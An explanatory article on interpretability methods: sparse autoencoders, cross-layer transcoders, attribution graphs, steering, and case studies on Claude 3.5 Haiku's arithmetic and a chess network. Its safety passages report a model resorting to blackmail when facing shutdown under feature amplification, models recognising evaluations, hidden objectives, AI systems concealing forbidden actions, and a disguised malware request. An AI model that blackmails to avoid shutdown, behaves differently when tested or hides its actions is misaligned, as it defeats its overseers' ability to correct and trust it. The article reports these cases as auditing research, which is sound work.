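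This single feature was about as accurate as an ordinary probe overall. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, so it must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels. The result therefore doesn't show a clear advantage for SAEs. Ordinary probes could also find both faults. For example, when Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

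### Steering with features

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, in order to change what it writes. To steer with an SAE feature $f$, researchers add its decoder direction $d_f$ to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, d_f .$$

Here $m_f$ is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding a "cake" direction might change a model's answer about its favourite food from mango to cake. The output stays the same if $\alpha$ is too small and can become nonsense if it is too large.

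In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether features that people understand better are also better for steering. The SAEs covered three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's interpretability score was its average on the usual description test.

Another language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any criterion gives zero. This prevents a model from scoring well by only repeating a word for the concept, such as "cake".

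Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's coefficient, which measures how often the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steers better. The coefficient is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and 0 if it is true of half. They then repeated the comparison using only features that seemed likely to steer well. To choose these, they amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed.

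| SAEs compared | Correlation, all sampled features | Correlation, selected features |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| About 50 active features per token | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

A coefficient of 0.30 means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, although each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs. After selection, the overall coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

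In the second result, the interpretability score still described each SAE as a whole, while the new steering score came from a few selected features. The result therefore does not show whether the more readable features within one SAE steer better or worse than the others. It does mean that an SAE's average description score is of little help in choosing one for steering.

Selecting features raised average steering scores on the three models from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so part of the gain may come from taking the highest score among several attempts.

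Features have some advantages over individual neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoder for Monosemantic Representation*. SAE features separated concepts more cleanly, and partly suppressing them gave more precise control over a concept than partly suppressing neurons. But neurons are a weaker baseline than a direction fitted to labelled examples of the concept.

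### Why a good signal can have no effect

A feature can detect a concept very well and still be useless for steering. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 whenever a text is about the colour green and 0 otherwise. Later layers use $a$ to choose the word "green" and $b$ to write colour codes for web pages. A probe could detect green perfectly from either number, but setting $b$ to zero would not change the model's answer when asked what colour grass is.

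More generally, if feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and writes in direction $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ reads the stream with weights $e_j$, then $i$ directly adds

$$f_i\, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of $j$. A probe needs only $f_i$ to vary with the concept. An effect also requires the dot product to be large for some later feature that matters to the answer. Even then, the addition may be too small to push the later feature past its threshold, or another feature may supply the same information.

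Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from Anthropic, describe a real case much like the invented one. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to mean "green". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse replacement for a model's MLPs, not an SAE. Both were active on the same word of the prompt, had similar top passages and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

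The features differed in their connections. The effective one fed later features for naming colours, including one that promoted saying "green", while the ineffective one fed features for hexadecimal colour codes, in which 00FF00 stands for green. If that was the ineffective feature's real role, suppressing it should affect answers about colour codes. Goel and colleagues suppressed it while asking for the hex value of green, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. This is stronger evidence than a matching description, because they used the connections to predict the result of a new experiment.

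They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
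|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The top passages, the usual basis for naming a feature, were barely better than guessing here, partly because Goel and colleagues chose features that looked alike. Downstream connections helped only modestly. In a group of four, the best score corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1 for the right feature, compared with 2.5 for guessing. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

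The same problem arises in safety work. Goel and colleagues studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one of the features made it resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. The effective feature was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. An auditor who monitored the others would have missed this one. However, the experiment shows only what amplifying this feature can cause, and a model that resorted to blackmail without amplification might do so for other reasons.

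### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and most steering methods require people to know which concept they want. An auditor investigating a strange model often doesn't know this, and so cannot collect labelled examples. SAEs have their best record in such cases. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but performed worse than simpler methods when his team at Google DeepMind already knew the concept.

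Several discoveries support the first half of that judgement. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs helped researchers find that models internally distinguish people and things they can recall facts about from those they cannot, and helped them uncover a hidden goal in a model. Marks and colleagues had trained that model to have a secret objective, which other researchers then tried to discover. This is a more demanding test than naming features, because there is a right answer that the auditors do not know in advance.

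Anthropic uses SAEs to audit its own models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers find a transcript in which the model does something worrying, then look for important features that were active in it. These features may point to more general tendencies, such as distress or an awareness of being tested.

An SAE lists features separately for every token, so even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations. That is far too many to read, and many concern only syntax or particular words. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a public report on that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic used pairs of contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of features.

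Der and colleagues instead averaged the residual stream over each user or assistant turn and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the right answer is 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

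The averaged features lost some detail. A language model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using them, compared with 95% using ordinary features. But it chose the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The ordinary features often contained specific phrases from the text, which help identify a turn but don't necessarily explain anything about it.

Natural language autoencoders are now an alternative to SAEs for auditing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Training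 rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions could be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

### Two laboratories change course

The harmful-intent results were part of the reason Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized basic research on SAEs in March 2025. Smith and colleagues said that their own results alone would not have justified this, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

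In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader turn from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. One reason was that newer models showed worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, but existing methods struggled with long reasoning and complex tasks. Another was that SAEs still left substantial errors, with no sign these would go away. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and concluded that this had taught it little about what SAEs were good for. It now recommends choosing a concrete task that can show whether a method works, then trying the simplest methods first.

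Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this single subtraction, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

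Google DeepMind continued to use SAEs for discovery, including finding faults in datasets and generating ideas about puzzling behaviour. It also remained interested in SAE research that tests whether auditors can uncover a model's hidden aims. Its wider strategy could miss important discoveries, since undirected research sometimes produces the most important ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team acknowledges this possibility and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do.

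Anthropic announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

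One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites real incidents, including AI systems attacking people's computers and trying to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and its activations may contain evidence that its written output does not.

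The team has also developed ways to read activations without SAEs. One is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved in October (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). It measures how small changes to an activation would affect later results, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the average to translate activations into words.

Anthropic still used SAE features in its audits in 2026. Der and colleagues explain that once researchers have found a relevant feature in a worrying transcript, they can use it as a probe to search other transcripts for the same pattern. They can also include it in an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt.

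## Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59: following a decision through a replacement model

An attribution graph is an attempt to show the steps between a prompt and its answer, which a list of active SAE features leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the current form of the method in March 2025. They tried it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. Arithmetic suits the method because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which ones activate a feature.

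### Why transcoders replaced SAEs

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives an example of why it is hard to trace features through an MLP. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and finds that on one sentence, a feature for Polish surnames in the first SAE helps activate a certain feature in the second. The researcher still can't tell what activates the later feature on other inputs. English surnames might activate it too, and in another sentence a Polish surname might not. The two features are connected through many nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input.

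A transcoder puts its own features in place of those neurons. Leaving out a constant, it learns to minimise

$$\Big\|\text{MLP}(x) - \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad z_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

An SAE has almost the same loss, but its target is $x$ itself instead of the MLP's output. With transcoders at two layers, the direct effect of an earlier feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ at the same token is again $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. The activation $z_i$ depends on the sentence, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection for any input. Transcoder features were also no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on the small open model Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

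### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

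$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Each feature therefore has one list of encoder weights and a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

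where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the combined length of all the decoder directions of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Once a feature is strongly active, making it stronger costs almost nothing more, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

The extra decoders shorten explanations. Language models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer shows each repetition as another step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features that all meant Copenhagen, while the CLT replaced them with features in the first layer. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

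But the model may not take the shorter path. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model does this too, the CLT graph omits it. In small constructed networks, a CLT can reproduce every output through a different mechanism from the one the network uses.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, an AI processor.

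### A copy that is exact on one prompt

Swapping all of a model's MLPs for the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. The most likely next token of an 18-layer replacement model matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Errors build up because each layer's features receive slightly wrong inputs from the layers below, and the CLT wasn't trained on such inputs.

A copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a new copy for every prompt, called the local replacement model:

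1. Run the original model on the prompt and record each MLP's output, all the attention weights, and the normalization denominators, which layers use to rescale the residual stream before reading it.
2. Replace the MLPs with CLT features.
3. At every layer and position, add a fixed error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the features' prediction.
4. Keep the attention weights and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

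None of these changes affects the output on the chosen prompt, so the local copy of Haiku answers 95 with exactly the same probability as Haiku itself. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains that the output is also unchanged in its adaptation of the method to image generators.

This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms absorb whatever the features miss. If an MLP's output were a single number, 10, and the features predicted 7, the error term would be 3 and the total would be 10. If the features predicted 0, the error term would be 10 and the total would still be 10. The local model differs from the original only when something changes. If a small edit raised the true output to 12 and the features' prediction from 7 to 8, the local model would still add 3 and give 11 instead of 12.

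### From features to a graph

Once attention and normalization are fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, so each feature's input splits exactly into contributions from earlier nodes. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes.

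The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_\ell\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how what the source writes at layer $\ell$ travels to the target's position and layer, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. If both features are at the same position and no attention head is involved, $J_\ell$ changes nothing, and $w_{s\to t}$ is a sum of dot products between what $s$ writes and what $t$ reads.

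A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. With invented numbers, a feature might receive 6 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another, −1 from a third and 1.5 from error nodes, for a total of 8. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) stress in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that these values are exact only for this prompt and only with attention and normalization held fixed. The values also don't show where an error term came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

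Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix $N$. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because of the absolute values, influence measures how much one node matters to another, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

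Finally, a person reads the top passages of the remaining features, names them, and merges those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. No automatic grouping method worked well enough for every case, so this step depends on judgement.

### Two paths to 95

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, two paths do most of the work. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion study of Haiku, give the main groups of features:

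| | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | "Add something near 57" | "Add something ending in 9" |
| Combining both numbers | "Something near 36 plus something near 60" | "Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" |
| Result | "The sum is near 92" | "The sum ends in 5" |

Neither result gives the answer alone, but together they do, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Both results feed features for sums that end in 95, which promote the answer. Another path, of intermediate precision, helps narrow down the size. The 9 in the tens place comes from the estimate of size, and nothing in the graph carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column.

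The middle row of the table contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, and simple algebra explains why the model needs something like them. A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of digits with the sum 5 directly from the two digits. Its input before the threshold, $h$, would be one number for the first digit plus another for the second, which means that

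$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A network can avoid this mistake by first detecting specific pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, and then grouping the pairs whose sums end in the same digit.

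When asked how it got 95, Haiku described a different method, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for that longer conversation and found that the same features contributed to the answer of 95. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

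The "6 + 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication comes next. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Another example is a table of astronomical observations in which a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6.

### Testing the paths

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions in Haiku itself. For each group of features, they set every activation to the negative of its original value and recorded the effects on later groups and on the answer. In many of their experiments, setting features to zero had too little effect to change the output.

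Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 weakened the "6 + 9" features and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. These results support the claim that the two paths run in parallel.

The answers are harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments confirm which features control the last digit, but they don't explain what the model does when half of the information is missing.

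Lindsey and colleagues ran a sharper test on the journal citation. They replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The graph implies that the last digit would change to 8, a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong.

Some of the other agreement was guaranteed. When attention is fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature follows from the same weights that produced the edge between them, so an experiment can hardly contradict it. The informative results are effects two or more steps away, especially on the answer. Researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect, which made success more likely.

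### One sum or all sums

The graph explains how Haiku adds 36 and 59, but not how it adds numbers in general. A joint report by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares their experiences with the method and describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between all features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features. General connections are much harder to interpret outside a subject as narrow as addition. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together.

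Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition. They found that language models represent numbers along a helix-like shape, and argued that the models add by rotating it. The joint report warns that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate lookup features, because they are trained to produce accurate outputs, not to preserve geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, since their features also separate size from last digit, but note that some important features, such as one for sums beginning with 95, do not fit a description based on rotations. Both accounts may be partly right, and a single graph is not enough evidence to choose between them.

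### What the scores measure

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely token | 50% in the 18-layer model | Final outputs of the original and the replacement model, without error terms |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% in the 18-layer model, 21.7% in Haiku | The features' predictions and the real MLP outputs |
| Replacement score | 0.61 with a CLT, 0.37 with per-layer transcoders | Influence that starts from the prompt and influence that starts from error nodes |
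| Influence and ablation | Correlation of 0.72 | A connection's strength in the graph and its effect in the original model |
| Response to perturbations | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer | Changes inside the local replacement model and inside the original |

The reconstruction errors are averages over layers, from the largest CLT for each model. These CLTs averaged 88 active features per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku. Reconstruction error was still a problem in November 2026, when *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for CLTs trained on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. The usual JumpReLU recipe left 32.2% of the variance unexplained. The paper's own method, which fixes the total number of active features per token but lets the number in each layer vary, left 27.1% unexplained with a fifth fewer active features. The middle layers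 were the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer received an equal share of active features, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained.

The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. Only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ of the influence starts from the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score also gives credit for paths that can be traced only part of the way. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. In this example it is $(0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8$, or about 0.67.

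The scores of 0.61 and 0.37 come from two example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". CLTs also did clearly better on average over a larger set of prompts. In the example, the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the CLT's advantage probably comes from its shorter paths. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 0.60 remains after 2.3 steps, while at 78% about 0.40 remains after 3.7 steps. These results are close to the actual scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

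A replacement model can improve even as its replacement score falls. In one experiment from the joint report, researchers further trained GPT-2 transcoders so that the whole replacement model would imitate the original's output. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction and judges replacement by the outputs of the whole model. It argues that a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own and respond to perturbations as the original does.

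The last two measures in the table concern mechanism. To get the correlation of 0.72, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature in 20 graphs to zero in the original model and recorded how much every later feature changed. This is a rank correlation, so a value of 1 would mean that the graph ordered all the effects correctly by size. Because the comparison ignores whether effects are positive or negative, a graph could score well even if it confused raising a feature with lowering it.

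For the last measure, they made the same small change inside the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. After one layer, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and detailed results between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. The squared difference was about 40% of the size of the true change. Both values became much worse over further layers.

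Larger CLTs matched the original model's outputs more often, but their responses to perturbations were, if anything, slightly less accurate. More features therefore improved fidelity but not mechanistic faithfulness. The case studies still succeeded because they used less demanding tests, changing whole groups of features at once and checking only the general direction of the effects.

Hanna and Ameisen later ran a more systematic test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model activates features for "accountant" before it writes "an". In the graph, these features appear to act partly through other features that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features like these automatically across a dataset. Setting them to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected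 many failures. Multiplying random features did not help. The interventions had much less effect when the researchers held all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. This supports the indirect path, which is the part of a graph that most needs testing. On sentences that required "a", however, the planning features made almost no difference.

### Questions the graph leaves unanswered

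Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Three kinds of failure stand out, and one follows directly from fixing the attention weights. In one multiple-choice question, Haiku was asked when World War II ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt. This is true but useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that letter and not to A or C. That decision is in the attention weights, which the graph takes as given.

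The same thing happens with simple repetition. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it.

A graph also contains only active features, so it omits mechanisms that work by keeping other features inactive. When Haiku is acting as an assistant, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Haiku can say which sport Michael Jordan plays partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show the suppression. Lindsey and colleagues found it by comparing Jordan with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to guess which of tens of millions of inactive features mattered.

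On unusual prompts, error nodes can hide almost all of the model's computation. In one example, a request to write malware was disguised with misspellings and random capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a weakness for safety work because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose.

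### Explaining attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added some of what was missing. The score behind each attention weight depends on the residual stream $x_q$ at the position that is looking for information and $x_k$ at the position that might supply it. If SAE features describe both, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

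$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j .$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights, $a_i^{(q)}$ and $a_j^{(k)}$ are feature activations at the two positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Constant and error terms make up the rest of the attention score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers look only at the pairs that contribute most. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to each edge.

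In the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed Haiku's choice as expected. Researchers could trace the explanation back one more step, to features for 1945 and the end of World War II, before error nodes blocked it.

The method also found a second way that Haiku handles arithmetic. When Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers 5 apart interacted with the 5 in the question, with no clear sign that Haiku computed the sum and compared it with 23. Some attention heads attended more when the difference between the numbers matched the number being added, and others when it did not. The same heads helped to check whether a banana is yellow.

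With these additions, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using an SAE at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. But an SAE does not replace the MLP, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and the graph loses the main advantage of transcoders. The attention scores also do not fully explain the attention weights, because a position can receive a high weight simply because the others scored low.

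Other researchers have looked for simpler descriptions of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in two open language models into contributions from a few interpretable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. After this training, 90% of the influence through attention involved 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, not the original.

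### A chess network with its attention replaced

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete attempt so far to include attention in a replacement model. It studies Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level even without searching through future moves. The network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Lin and colleagues used transcoders to describe its MLPs and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) to describe its attention layers. Lorsa replaces a layer's attention heads with thousands of very simple ones, each of which moves a single number between squares. Only a few are active on any square. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's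 own neurons 2.05.

To connect the features, Lin and colleagues removed each one from the original network and measured the changes in later features and in the probability of a move. These measurements include effects that work by changing attention, which a local replacement model leaves out. They also need no error terms, but without error nodes, anything the features miss is left out unmarked.

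In the main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. Three Lorsa features on h7 drew on the bishop's square. Blocking that connection in all three reduced the probability of the checkmate only to 23.4%, but reversing the features' contributions reduced it to 0.7%. Another feature marked squares that Black's rook defended. Copying its activation onto h7, which the rook does not defend, lowered the probability to 9.3%. Each change fits the chess logic, since a defended pawn would rule out the checkmate.

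Lin and colleagues also tried to explain why the network did not give checkmate a higher probability. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 91.7%, and setting an "own pawn" feature on that square to zero raised it to 90.6%. The close agreement is unsurprising because this feature is in the first layer and detects the player's own pawns perfectly, so zeroing it is almost the same as removing the pawn.

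Their explanation is that the pawn makes the network overvalue its defensive position. Directly testing the later steps produced much smaller effects. Reversing a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, and making another square look threatened lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points. These steps therefore account for only a small part of the pawn's effect.

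## Two small networks whose replacements reach the right answer by the wrong steps

Nobody knows exactly how Claude 3.5 Haiku or Leela Chess Zero works, so when an intervention has a weaker effect than a graph predicts, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or just incomplete. Two experiments avoid this problem by using networks so small that researchers can write down every step. In both, a transcoder reproduces the right outputs through a mechanism the network doesn't have.

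### A feature for one repeated example

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, so −0.4 becomes 0.4. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The first neuron handles positive values and the second handles negative ones. No neuron reads more than one number.

Olah trained transcoders on inputs in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. They recovered the network's own neurons almost exactly. He then repeated one input many times in the training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

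$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $s$ and $b$ are constants. This "datapoint feature" is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. It would be a good description of a network that had memorized $p$, but this network treats $p$ like any other input.

The features for the first three numbers changed too, so they were no longer active on $p$. For example, let $s = 1$, $b = 2$, and the feature for the first number be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, with matching features for the second and third. These weights are invented, but they have the same structure as those Olah found.

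| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
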